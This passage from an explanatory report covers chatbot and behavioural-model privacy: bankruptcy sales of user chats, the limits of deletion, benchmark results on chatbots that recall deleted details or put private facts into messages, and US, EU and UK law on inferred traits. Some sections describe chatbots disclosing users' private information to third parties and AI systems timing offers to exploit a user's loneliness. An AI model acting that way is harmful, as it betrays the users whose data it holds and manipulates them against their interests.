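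- **Users who gave a false age.** The figure of 2.1 million counts accounts registered to minors. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 may look like an adult in the records.
- **The AI models.** The buyer gets the models too, and the company says it trains them on users' conversations. The states wanted the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data as well.

The exclusion of children's records does not protect adults who told a therapist character about an eating disorder or suicidal thoughts, although the states had asked for sensitive chats from users of any age to be left out of the sale. The company did not say in its announcement what would happen to the records it withheld.

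### What 23andMe's customers got

The closest precedent is 23andMe, a DNA testing company that went bankrupt in March 2025 while holding the genetic data of about 15 million customers. Hackers had obtained information on nearly seven million of them in 2023.

In June 2025, 28 attorneys general objected to 23andMe selling its customers' genetic data without each customer's express consent, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Connecticut Enters Multistate Legal Fight to Protect Genetic Information* (2025). The company called getting that consent unwarranted and impractical with so many customers, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI). It had a point, since many customers would never have answered an email asking for it. The states replied that a customer's failure to respond is a poor basis for selling their genetic data.

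Several of the states dropped their opposition in return for notice to customers, regulatory safeguards and a permanent right to have genetic data deleted, but the states did not get a requirement for individual consent. The sale to TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit controlled by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, closed on 14 July 2025 after the court approved it.

| | 23andMe | Character.AI |
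|---|---|---|
| Records | Genetic data of about 15 million customers | Chats, metadata and risk scores from more than 21 million US accounts |
| Buyer | A non-profit run by the company's co-founder | A new company backed by an investment firm |
| Privacy ombudsman | Yes | Yes, after the company argued against one |
| Fresh consent from each customer | Not required | Not required under the November contract |
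| Deletion after the sale | Permanent right | No commitment in the November contract |
| Children's accounts | Not a central issue | Excluded, according to the company |
| Stage reached | Sale closed in July 2025 | Court hearing on 7 and 8 December 2026 |

23andMe's customers were lucky in their buyer. Wojcicki had founded the business, wanted to continue it and had a reputation to protect, so she had reasons to accept the states' terms. Smirks and Pangs was less than three weeks old when it won the auction, so it had no track record with users to judge it by.

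Judge Shannon could give Character.AI's users a similar right to deletion by making it a condition of the sale. But the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, demands that the order impose no duties it has not agreed to. If that term survived the auction, the buyer might be able to withdraw if it disliked the order. Character.AI has named a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, so the platform would not necessarily close if the first buyer withdrew, and the judge has some room to insist on the condition.

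## Can a behavioural model be deleted, or built to hold less?

A right to deletion, like the one 23andMe's customers won, helps only if the company can remove the data. This is hard with a behavioural model because the company holds it in several forms, and erasing one often leaves the others.

### What a deletion request reaches

Suppose Denise linked her checking account to ChatGPT, asked it about her spending for a few months, and now wants OpenAI to keep none of her data. OpenAI provides a separate control for each kind.

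| What Denise does | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects her bank | Synced account data, from OpenAI and Plaid, within 30 days | Chats, financial memories and other apps' Plaid connections |
| Disconnects Experian | OpenAI's copy of her credit report, within 30 days | Chats and financial memories |
| Deletes a tax document | The file | The tax estimate and the chat |
| Archives a chat | Nothing | The chat and any bank data in it |
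| Deletes a chat | The chat, within 30 days, with some exceptions | The bank connection |

Disconnecting the bank removes the transactions but not what ChatGPT wrote about them. If it once told Denise that she had spent $920 late at night, that sentence stays until she deletes the chat. OpenAI says elsewhere that her memory summary and other saved memories stay too. Having separate controls lets users stop sharing new transactions and keep old advice, but those who assume that disconnecting the bank removes everything that came from it may leave financial information behind without realising.

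According to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, the company erases deleted chats unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons, as it had to under the 2025 court order.

In an app that worked out Denise's trigger pattern, a deletion request would get harder to carry out at each stage. Raw records are the easiest to erase, because each mood score and payment is filed under her account. Computed features are usually erased with them, unless the software has saved the result separately, as ChatGPT does with the tax estimate.

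An inferred trait or a text memory can outlast its sources. "Impulsive when low" still makes sense after the 18 nights of entries behind it are deleted. To delete the trait along with those entries, the company would need a record of which entries it came from.

Backups delay deletion. Companies copy their databases in case of failure, and they often can't remove one person from a copy, so that person's record stays there until a newer backup replaces it. If the company restores an old backup, the record comes back unless someone repeats the deletion. Other companies may have copies too. Plaid deletes the data from the ChatGPT connection but may keep some information where the law permits or requires it. If Denise's app had uploaded her email address to an advertising platform, she would have to ask the platform herself to delete it.

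A language model trained on Denise's chats is the hardest to change. If she left training on in her ChatGPT settings, OpenAI may already have used those chats. Training adjusts billions of numbers slightly for each piece of text, so the model contains no entry for her that an engineer could erase. The developer can train a new model without her data, but doing so for every request is far too expensive. It can also try "unlearning", further training meant to stop the model from reproducing the information, but nobody can yet do this reliably. The risk to any one user is probably small, because a language model is much more likely to repeat text that appeared many times in its training data than a remark that appeared once.

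### Do chatbots forget when told to?

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested deletion in *FORGETMENOT* using free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two users, each with 83 personal details rare enough that a chatbot could not easily guess them, and mentioned the details in ordinary conversations. They then deleted the chats (and, in a further test, the memories as well), waited 48 hours and asked for each detail directly.

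| Chatbot | Details revealed after deleting only the chats | Details revealed after deleting chats and memories |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |

Replika still revealed 13.4% after a full deletion. The Gemini accounts lacked the memory-deletion option that Google describes, so the researchers followed Google's alternative instructions. Some correct answers may have been guesses, but ChatGPT also mentioned one invented user's ulcerative colitis and an H-1B visa approval.

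The 48-hour wait limits what this shows, because OpenAI promises deletion within 30 days and the details might have been gone by then. The results were also erratic. In a second set of conversations, which included phrases such as "remember this", Copilot's figure fell from 33.3% to 1.9% after full deletion. Still, a company that needs 30 days to clear its servers could immediately stop its chatbot from using the data, and some of these companies apparently did not.

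Users also have trouble finding what to delete. After the ordinary conversations, ChatGPT's memory page showed 39.8% of the details, but ChatGPT revealed about 71% when asked directly.

The software that developers use to give their own chatbots a memory did worse. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested five such systems with 100 requests to forget a fact, and counted a success only if the chatbot had known the fact beforehand. The researchers' own prototype, MilaMem, succeeded 47% of the time and a system called Letta 19%. The other three never did, partly because of how the researchers connected them. Mem0, for example, can delete a record by its ID number, but the test did not use that function. MilaMem only hides a "deleted" memory from searches and keeps the original in a log, so its 47% does not show that the data was erased.

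### The right to erasure

The GDPR lets people ask a company to erase their data, for example if the company no longer needs it, used it unlawfully, or relied on consent they have since withdrawn. The company normally has a month to respond. If it erases the data, it must also tell anyone it gave the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

The right has limits. A company can refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. Withdrawing consent does not require the company to delete the data if it has another legal ground for using it. A betting company that profiles customers under its legitimate interests, as Sky Betting argued it could, may keep a profile until the customer objects. It can then try to show that its reasons outweigh the objection, unless the objection is to direct marketing,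 which the company must accept.

An inferred trait is personal data under the GDPR if it relates to someone the company can identify, so the right to erasure covers it. California's law is narrower because it only lets consumers delete information that a business collected "from" them, and a company could argue that Denise never supplied the conclusion "impulsive when low".

The UK's data protection regulator accepts in draft guidance quoted by Jarin and colleagues that erasing data from a trained model may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model. A company is unlikely to do that for one user, but a regulator can order it on behalf of many.

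### Kurbo and the destruction of algorithms

Kurbo was a weight-management app for children aged 8 to 17, owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. In a 2022 complaint, the US government alleged that the app had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Settles With Weight Loss Company Over Children's Data* (2022), the government also alleged that the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13, and that hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13. Axios' *FTC* (2022) reported that WW kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked for its deletion, even for accounts unused for years.

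The FTC announced that WW had agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data it had illegally collected from children under 13, and destroy any algorithms derived from it. The settlement covered even models built only "in part" on the children's data, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). It also barred the company from keeping children's data for more than a year. A Kurbo executive told NutritionInsight's *Weight watching for children?* (2022) that the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing and that Kurbo had never sold data.

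Deleting only the data would have let WW keep whatever it had learned from it. The remedy took that away too, so WW had less to gain from collecting data illegally and deleting it after being caught. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* described the remedy as new under the children's privacy law, although the FTC had already imposed it on Cambridge Analytica in 2019 and the photo app Everalbum in 2021.

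The remedy is still uncommon. The FTC has included it in at least four later settlements, with the education platform Edmodo, the doorbell-camera maker Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, and the antivirus company Avast in 2024. None of them required a company to destroy a large language model. A regulator would probably hesitate to require that, because millions of people who did nothing wrong might lose a product they use, and the developer might lose an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars over a small part of its training data.

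### Do chatbots keep information in its proper context?

Users who never ask for deletion rely on the chatbot to use what it has stored only where it belongs. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests this, drawing on Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. The researchers created ten fictional users with an average of 147 stored facts each, gave a language model all of a user's facts, and asked it to write messages to people such as a landlord or a loan officer. Another model, GPT-5, had labelled which facts each message needed and which it should leave out. To avoid debatable cases, the researchers used only labels that stayed the same when GPT-5 played three kinds of person, from very private to unconcerned.

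A fact counted as a violation if the model revealed it even once where it should not have, across about 46 tasks with five attempts at each. This standard is strict, but it is realistic because a disclosure can't be taken back once, for example, a landlord has read about a tenant's divorce. GPT-5 violated 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five attempts at each task, the figure was 25.1%. One model included the user's new dose of blood pressure medication in a message to a college's financial aid office.

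The newest scores come from *PrivacyAlign* (June 2026), which had to create new labels because Mireshghallah and colleagues had not released theirs.

| Labels | Model | Facts wrongly revealed | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| 2025 | Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 46.3% |
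| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 60.1% |

GPT-5.5's 2.6% may overstate its improvement because GPT-5.5 also wrote the 2026 labels, so the test measured it against its own judgement. It also left out more than half of the facts it had marked as necessary. Some of the labels are doubtful too. One marks an employee's recovery from addiction as necessary information for a performance review.

In a second test in *PrivacyAlign*, people's judgements guided the scoring. GPT-5.5 leaked something sensitive in 23.3% of 200 scenarios, and in 14.5% when instructed to protect privacy. In one scenario, a charity worker asked it to write a grant request, and it included the charity's bank balance. The scenarios were chosen because models tend to leak in them, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use, but they are a better guide than the 2.6% figure to how far GPT-5.5's judgement differs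 from people's.

Instructions alone don't work well. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to be more careful, it revealed fewer private facts but also fewer necessary ones. Training can do better. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a method that cut a small model's violations on CIMemories from about 26% to under 5%. But training for other goals can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model trained further to be helpful may start sharing private memories where they are irrelevant. In tests where AI agents talked to each other on users' behalf, *Loose Lips* (2026) found no model that shared most of what the task needed while leaking little.

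### Designs that hold less

The simplest safeguard is short retention, because an app cannot leak data it no longer holds. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that GPT-5's violations rose steadily as they added private facts to its memory, while it included no more of the facts its tasks needed. Old, irrelevant entries therefore added risk without benefit. For Denise, though, a 30-day limit would leave about six low-mood nights on record at a time. That is too few to show a trigger pattern, so she would have to choose between seeing the pattern and having the protection of short retention.

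An app could hold less about a user by keeping only what will matter later. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems that skip conversations about passing matters, using 20 simulated users. When the researchers told the system which conversations to skip, it kept more of what the user needed within a fixed amount of storage, but it improved little when it had to decide for itself. The tests measured usefulness, not privacy, but software that cannot tell a passing question from a lasting concern will also store too much.

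Replacing entries with summaries does not reliably protect privacy. Goel and colleagues compared Mem0, which condenses conversations into short facts, with a system that gives the chatbot recent messages word for word. Both leaked private information in about 69% of 729 writing tasks. Mem0 was also less helpful, with 77% of its answers rated good compared with 95% for the other system. Mem0's designers did not build it to protect privacy, and summaries chosen for that purpose could do better. A monthly average mood reveals much less than 30 dated journal entries, but a summary such as "Denise shops online when she feels low" reveals more than most single entries.

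Separating health memories from financial ones would prevent the join that produced Denise's pattern, and would have kept the blood pressure medication out of the letter to the financial aid office. It would not stop errors within a subject, which were common. GPT-5 gave that office 81.7% of the financial facts it needed, but also revealed 14.3% of the financial facts it should have withheld. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that earlier tests gave the model its memories as one flat list, so they cannot show how much grouping by subject would help.

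Goel and colleagues tested two rules enforced by a language model. The first barred MilaMem from storing a category of facts, such as health. The system could recall every forbidden fact without the rule and at most 15.6% with it, but the rule also made it lose 15.5% of the facts it was allowed to keep. The second rule let the chatbot see sensitive memories only when the task clearly needed them. With it, the share of tasks with a leak fell from 57.6% to 31.8%, but the share of helpful answers also fell, from 74.9% to 70.1%. The second rule seems worthwhile for a wellness app, although almost a third of the tasks still had a leak.

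Asking before saving a sensitive inference would let users make a decision that ChatGPT's older memory made for them. There would probably be few questions, which weakens the usual objection that people would tire of them, as RTM did of his tick boxes. The 766 users with saved memories in Zaman and Hoque's audit had about nine entries each, of which fewer than two scored above the lowest risk level. Newer systems that rewrite a whole profile in the background would need to ask more often. Asking would also catch accidental saving. When Jarin and colleagues pasted in text containing phrases like "remember this", the share of details that Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. Goel and colleagues' tests do not yet cover asking for approval, so it is unknown how reliably a chatbot would do it.

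With on-device processing, the user's phone stores the record and does the calculations. A thief who breaks into the company's servers won't find the record there, and neither a court nor a bankruptcy buyer can get it from the company. Anyone who can unlock the phone can still read the record, and Denise might have to hand it over in her divorce. Users must also trust that nothing leaves the phone, which is the point in dispute in the lawsuit against Opal.

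A phone can run only small models, which tend to be more likely to leak private information when they write on the user's behalf. In the human-guided test in *PrivacyAlign*, the small Qwen3-4B leaked in 63.0% of scenarios. Special training cut the leak rate of another small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, from 56.1% to 28.6%, close to that of GPT-5.5, but the trained model left out something the task needed in 51.2% of scenarios, compared with 18.3% for GPT-5.5. Small models are better suited to narrower jobs that don't involve writing to anyone, such as matching moods with payments.

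### Why noise protects one answer but not a month of them

A company may also want statistics, such as how many of its users shop late when they feel low. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person from the data a company receives or publishes. The simplest way to achieve it is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. A version for Denise's phone could work like this:

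1. The app asks whether she bought something tonight that she regrets.
2. The phone flips a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the phone sends her true answer.
3. If it lands tails, the phone flips again and sends "yes" for heads or "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

The phone sends the truth half the time because of the first coin, and half of the remaining time by luck, so each answer is true 75% of the time. A "yes" arrives with probability 0.75 if the truth is yes and 0.25 if it is no. The privacy loss is the natural logarithm of the ratio between these two:

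ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

This means one answer can at most triple the odds that something is true of her. If an observer thought there was a 10% chance that she had regretted a purchase, a "yes" would raise it to 25%, and she could still plausibly deny the regret.

The company can still estimate the share of users who truly regret a purchase. If that share is *p*, the share of "yes" answers will be 0.25 + 0.5*p*. If 40% of 10,000 users send "yes", *p* is about 30%, give or take two percentage points.

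The protection weakens if the app asks every night about something that stays the same, such as whether the user has a gambling problem. The phone flips new coins for each answer, so an observer who sees the answers from many nights can guess that the more frequent one is true.

| Answers about an unchanged state | Total privacy loss | Chance that the majority guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 25% |
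| 5 | 5.5 | 10% |
| 15 | 16.5 | 1.7% |
| 30 | 33.0 | 0.3% |

The last figure counts a 15–15 tie as a wrong guess. After a month, the noise hides almost nothing, although each answer on its own is as well protected as the first.

The phone could add enough noise to keep the total loss over 30 nights at ln 3, but it would then send the truth only about 50.9% of the time, and the company would need roughly 750 times as many users to measure one night's figure as precisely. Alternatively, the phone could flip the coins once and send the same answer every night. This works while her state stays the same. When it changes, the phone has to flip again, and a switch in the answers may reveal roughly when her life changed.

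Long-term records are even harder to protect because their entries are related. Poor sleep, low moods and late payments can all be signs of the same depression, so an observer can combine noisy answers to different questions as easily as repeated answers to the same question. An app that asks three such questions a night uses up privacy about three times as fast as one that asks a single question.

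Noise would also make the record less useful to Denise, because her app can't reliably lock her card on the right evenings if her recorded mood is wrong a quarter of the time. Her phone could keep the accurate record and send the company only noisy answers, few enough to keep the total privacy loss small.

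## Which laws limit these models, and what do they leave out?

Most companies have little commercial reason to hold less data about their users, so users' protection depends heavily on the law. Some privacy laws apply only to certain holders, such as hospitals or banks. Others protect certain types of data, mainly health data, and a few forbid particular uses. The same information about a user can therefore have strict protection in one company's database and almost none in another's.

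Two records about Denise, the fictional receptionist, illustrate the gaps in these laws. "Journals about panic attacks" is a text memory that a wellness app might save from what she writes. It is plainly about her health, and she supplied the information herself. "Overspends when lonely" is a trait inferred from her moods and card payments. It sounds less medical, but a company can use it to decide when to sell her something.

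### Laws that apply to certain holders

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), passed in 1996, is the main US medical privacy law. It covers health insurers, firms that process medical claims, and health care providers who handle billing and similar transactions electronically. It also covers contractors who handle patient data for them, known as "business associates".

HIPAA usually does not cover an app that Denise downloads for herself. If her therapist's clinic gave her that app and the developer ran it on the clinic's behalf, HIPAA would protect the same note about panic attacks, and the developer could not use it for marketing without her written authorisation. If Denise asks the clinic to send her records to an app she chose, HIPAA generally stops applying to that copy once it arrives.

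The main federal financial privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, covers companies "significantly engaged" in financial activities. These include banks, lenders, tax preparers, and probably most apps that collect bank data to give budgeting advice. It is less clear whether the law covers a general chatbot that reads bank accounts as one feature among many.

The Act protects nearly everything a company learns about a customer while providing a financial service, so a budgeting app's conclusion that someone "overspends when lonely" would probably count. But the protection is weak. The company must explain what it shares, keep the data secure and let customers opt out of some sharing with unaffiliated companies. The opt-out has exceptions, including one for joint marketing with another financial company. Denise could not use the Act to stop the app from drawing the conclusion or using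 it to sell her its own cash advances.

### Laws that apply to certain data

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule was written for health records that HIPAA does not cover. Since its 2024 amendments, it has clearly covered apps that track mental health, sleep or diet if they can draw information from more than one source, such as the user's typing and the phone's sensors. After a breach, the company must notify the users and the FTC, and sometimes the media. A breach includes the company's own disclosure of data without the user's authorisation, which is why the FTC could use the rule against apps that passed health data to advertisers.

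A wellness app that stored either of Denise's records would probably have to follow this rule, but a budgeting app that stored only "overspends when lonely" probably would not, because it does not offer to track anyone's health. The rule also does not limit what an app may conclude about a user, how long it may keep the conclusion, or what it may share with the user's permission.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act has applied to most companies since March 2024. A company needs consent to collect health data beyond what the requested service requires, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorisation, valid for one year, to sell it. A deletion request also applies to companies that received the data. Users can sue companies that violate the Act.

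The Act expressly covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. For example, the state attorney general's guidance treats a retailer's pregnancy score for a shopper as health data, even though the purchases used to calculate it are not.

Whether the Act covers "overspends when lonely", as it does a pregnancy score, depends on how the company uses the trait. If the company uses it to find people who may be depressed, it is identifying their mental health status, and the Act applies. If it uses the trait only to time discounts, it can argue that loneliness is an ordinary feeling. A finance company may not need that argument, because the Act exempts information that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act governs. A budgeting app may therefore face fewer limits on the trait than a meditation app would, because the weaker federal law applies instead of the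 stronger state one.

California's privacy law covers personal information whether or not it counts as health data. Its definition includes inferences used to build a profile of someone's "psychological trends, predispositions, behavior" and similar characteristics, which fits "overspends when lonely" almost exactly. But for ordinary inferences, the law mainly gives users a right to see them and to stop their sale, and it exempts information covered by the federal financial privacy law.

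The GDPR applies to nearly every company that handles personal data in the EU or UK, so both of Denise's records have some protection there. The company needs a legal ground for using them, must tell her what it uses them for and must not keep them longer than that purpose requires. Special category data, which includes health data, has more protection. A company may not use it unless an exception applies, and for a commercial app the exception is usually explicit consent. The note about panic attacks clearly qualifies as health data. Whether the inferred trait also qualifies as special category data depends on three rulings by the EU's Court of Justice.

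- In August 2022 the court considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put officials' declarations online, including the names of their partners. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, so the court held that data counts as special category data even if it reveals the sensitive fact only through comparison or deduction.
- In July 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, it held that the protection applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.
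- In October 2024 it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from a pharmacy selling through Amazon were health data. The customer might have been buying for someone else, but a degree of probability was enough.

Together these rulings cover many inferred traits. They would apply to a company even if its depression flag was usually wrong or it never meant to diagnose anyone. It is unclear whether they cover "overspends when lonely", because loneliness is not an illness and the court has not ruled on traits that only make an illness more likely. Denise's case would be stronger if the app had derived the trait from a log of low moods, which is closer to health data than a list of purchases is.

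A draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, would have limited special category protection to data that reveals a sensitive fact directly, excluding data from which the fact can only be inferred. The draft leaked in November 2025, and the Commission dropped the change before publishing the proposal later that month.

UK courts may consider the three rulings but do not have to follow them, because the Court of Justice made them after the UK had left the EU's legal system. The Information Commissioner's guidance gives more weight to how certain the inference is and whether the company intends to draw it or to treat someone differently because of it. A company that stores "overspends when lonely" to act on it would have trouble calling the inference accidental, but it could still dispute that the trait concerns health. The appeal judges did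 not decide a similar question about RTM's betting records.

Whether an inference such as "overspends when lonely" counts as health data now matters more in the UK. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has given companies more freedom to let software alone make important decisions about people, such as whether to lend to them. The old restrictions mostly remain for decisions that use special category data, which includes health data. If the inference is not health data, a lender could more easily let software use it to refuse someone a loan, though the lender would have to tell them about the decision and let them contest it.

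### Laws that forbid certain uses

In the United States, the broadest limit on use is the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which covers almost any company and type of data. The FTC relied on it against BetterHelp and Hims & Hers. The ban is easiest to enforce when a company has broken a promise, so a company that promises little is harder to sue.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 applies when a company supplies information about someone's character or way of living for decisions on credit, insurance or jobs. If a finance app told lenders that a user "overspends when lonely", for use in credit decisions, the user would have a right to see the record and dispute it. If the app sold the same information to a clothes shop that wanted to time its discounts, the Act probably would not apply.

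Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots is narrower but stricter. It covers chatbots that hold therapist-like conversations, if the company presents them as able to help with mental health or a reasonable user would believe they can. With a few exceptions, the company may not sell or share what a Utah user types, or use it to decide what to advertise to them. The company may, however, use the conversation to decide whether to show an advert for the chatbot itself. The law would keep "journals about panic attacks" away from advertisers but leave open the harder case of an app that promotes its own paid plan when a user is distressed. The law does not cover budgeting chatbots.

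The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from using special category data to profile people for targeted adverts, even if they agree. Most wellness apps are not platforms in this sense, but Facebook is, so in a case like BetterHelp's the ban would apply to the company that received the data.

### The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation

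Two bans in the EU's AI Act come closest to addressing what a company could do with a trigger pattern. Both have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks either can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans also cover companies outside the EU that offer AI systems there. The UK has no equivalent law.

| | Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerability |
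|---|---|---|
| What the AI system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on the person | Appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Materially distorts their behaviour |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

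Both bans cover effects as well as aims, so they might reach a chatbot that learned to exploit people without anyone at the company intending it. But the thresholds are high. Suppose a shop's AI system sends Denise a discount after 11 p.m. on a night when she feels lonely. A lawyer would first have to show that her loneliness counts as a vulnerability. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines accept that being heavily in debt can be a specific social or economic situation, but they exclude loneliness because anyone may experience it. They suggest that the ban on manipulation might cover it instead. If Denise had a long-term panic disorder, it might count as a disability, so the law could protect her better against exploitation of her panic attacks than of her loneliness, which the shop was exploiting.

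The lawyer would also have to show significant harm, which can be financial and can build up over time. But Denise spent only a few hundred dollars on her low-mood nights and might have bought some of those things anyway. RTM's losses would be much easier to call significant. The shop could also avoid the Act by not using AI, since the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people have written, such as "If her mood is 2 or lower after 11 p.m., send the offer."

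The Act's rules on emotion recognition mostly do not cover mood-tracking apps. They apply to systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data from the technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Lawmakers were worried about software meant to read feelings from faces and voices, because people express emotions differently and the science is weak.

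A mood score that Denise types is not biometric data, and neither are her purchases. The Commission's guidelines count inferring emotions from how someone types as emotion recognition, but not inferring them from what the person writes. The emotion recognition rules would therefore cover an app that detected distress from the tone of a voice diary, but not one that detected it from the transcript. The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools. Elsewhere, it treats these systems as high-risk and requires companies to tell people when one is inferring their emotions.

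Changes to the Act in 2026 did little to close these gaps. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for many high-risk systems, including emotion recognition, from August 2026 to December 2027. They kept the two bans and added one on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent.

British consumer law may be a better fit for Denise's case. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 forbids aggressive selling that uses undue influence, whether or not the seller uses AI. Under the Act, people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances as well as their age or health. Since April 2025 the competition regulator has been able to fine companies for breaches without going to court, but it would still have to show that the timing of an ordinary discount amounted to undue influence.

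### The American rule on bank data

In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule, known as Section 1033 after part of a 2010 law, that would have directly limited secondary use of bank data. It required banks to pass customers' data free of charge to companies the customers had authorised, and *§ 1033.421 Third party obligations* limited what those companies could do with it.

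Under the rule, Denise's budgeting app could collect, use and keep her bank data only as far as was reasonably necessary to provide the service she had asked for. Targeted advertising, selling the data and cross-selling other products would not count as part of that service. The app could collect data for at most a year before asking her permission again. If she said no, or withdrew her permission earlier, the app would have to stop using and keeping the old data unless that was still necessary to provide the service. She could also ask for the name of every company that had received the data.

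The app could therefore show Denise that she overspends when lonely, as part of its advice, but could not use that conclusion to sell her a cash advance. This limit goes further than most of the laws above because it applies whether or not the trait concerns her health. However, the app may use the data to improve the service, which could cover a good deal of analysis. A company can also ask for separate express consent to use the data for advertising, cross-selling or resale, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Reopens Its Open Banking Rule for Comment* explains. The rule would not protect the note about panic attacks, because it did not come from a bank.

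The rule has not been repealed, but the CFPB cannot enforce it. Banks sued the day the agency finalised it. Under new leadership, the CFPB agreed with them that the rule was unlawful, then decided to rewrite it. On 29 October 2025, federal judge Danny Reeves barred the agency from enforcing the rule until the rewrite is complete.

The 2010 law gives data rights to a consumer or to an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for them. In the Eastern District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge Reeves reasoned that agents and trustees owe a duty of loyalty, so "representative" probably has a similar meaning and does not include every company a customer authorises. A trade group for financial technology companies argued that a representative is simply someone who acts for another person. Reeves also thought the CFPB had probably failed to consider how several parts of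 its open banking rule combined to affect data security. He was predicting who would win, not deciding the case, and the appeals have been on hold since 30 March 2026, according to Orrick's *Sixth Circuit pauses appeals challenging CFPB's open banking rule pending rulemaking* (2026).

If his reading holds up, an app that owed Denise real loyalty might have a legal right to her bank data, while an ordinary app would not. Ordinary apps would not necessarily lose access, though, because banks, aggregators and apps keep signing private agreements to share data, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026). The injunction therefore suspended the limits on use while much of the sharing continued.

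Consumer Finance Monitor also suggests that state attorneys general might enforce the existing rule, since the injunction binds only the CFPB. The judge's order does bar only the CFPB, but he wrote in his reasoning that the right course was to postpone the rule's effective date, which would leave the states nothing to enforce. A state that tried to enforce the rule would probably have to argue over whether the order or the reasoning controls.

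The CFPB sent its new Section 1033 open banking proposal to the White House for review in August 2026 without publishing the contents, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The proposal was still under review in October, according to Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026). The CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* lists privacy among the four issues the agency is reconsidering, along with security, fees, and who can act as a representative.

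Consumer Finance Monitor thinks the CFPB may loosen the limits on secondary use of data, while JD Supra's *Glimmers Of Clarity Appear Amid Open Banking Disarray* suggests that it could tighten them, even for companies that use the data to improve their services for all customers. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, wants to keep the limits. Banks have a commercial reason to support them, because the limits apply to companies that receive the data but not to the bank that already holds it.

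Two sets of bills could fill the gap. Companion bills in New York, still in committee in October, would also restrict companies to what is reasonably necessary for the product the customer requested, and would cover more kinds of account. In Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act would update the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and limit collection and disclosure to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for each stated purpose. The difference matters to Denise because she decides what service to request, but the company writes the stated purpose, which could be "to offer you relevant products". The federal bill would also override state privacy laws for the financial companies it covers.

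### The SEC's withdrawn proposal on steering investors

In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokers and investment advisers, proposed rules on "predictive data analytics", covering any algorithm, model or similar method that a firm uses to predict or direct investors' behaviour. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the rules were meant to stop firms from using such technology to influence investors in ways that harm them and benefit the firm.

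Under the proposal, a firm would have had to check whether its technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. If it did, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, rather than just disclose it. Suppose a trading app earned money from each trade, and its software found that a user, Denise, traded more on evenings when she was lonely and sent her prompts at those times. Disclosing this in the app's terms of service would not have met the requirement.

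Supporters, including then SEC chair Gary Gensler, argued that software can now adjust prompts to each investor and that a conflict of interest built into it can harm millions of people at once. Existing rules leave a gap because brokers must act in a customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, but a broker can argue that a notification or a burst of confetti is not a recommendation. Disclosure is also a weak remedy for a message that works because of its timing.

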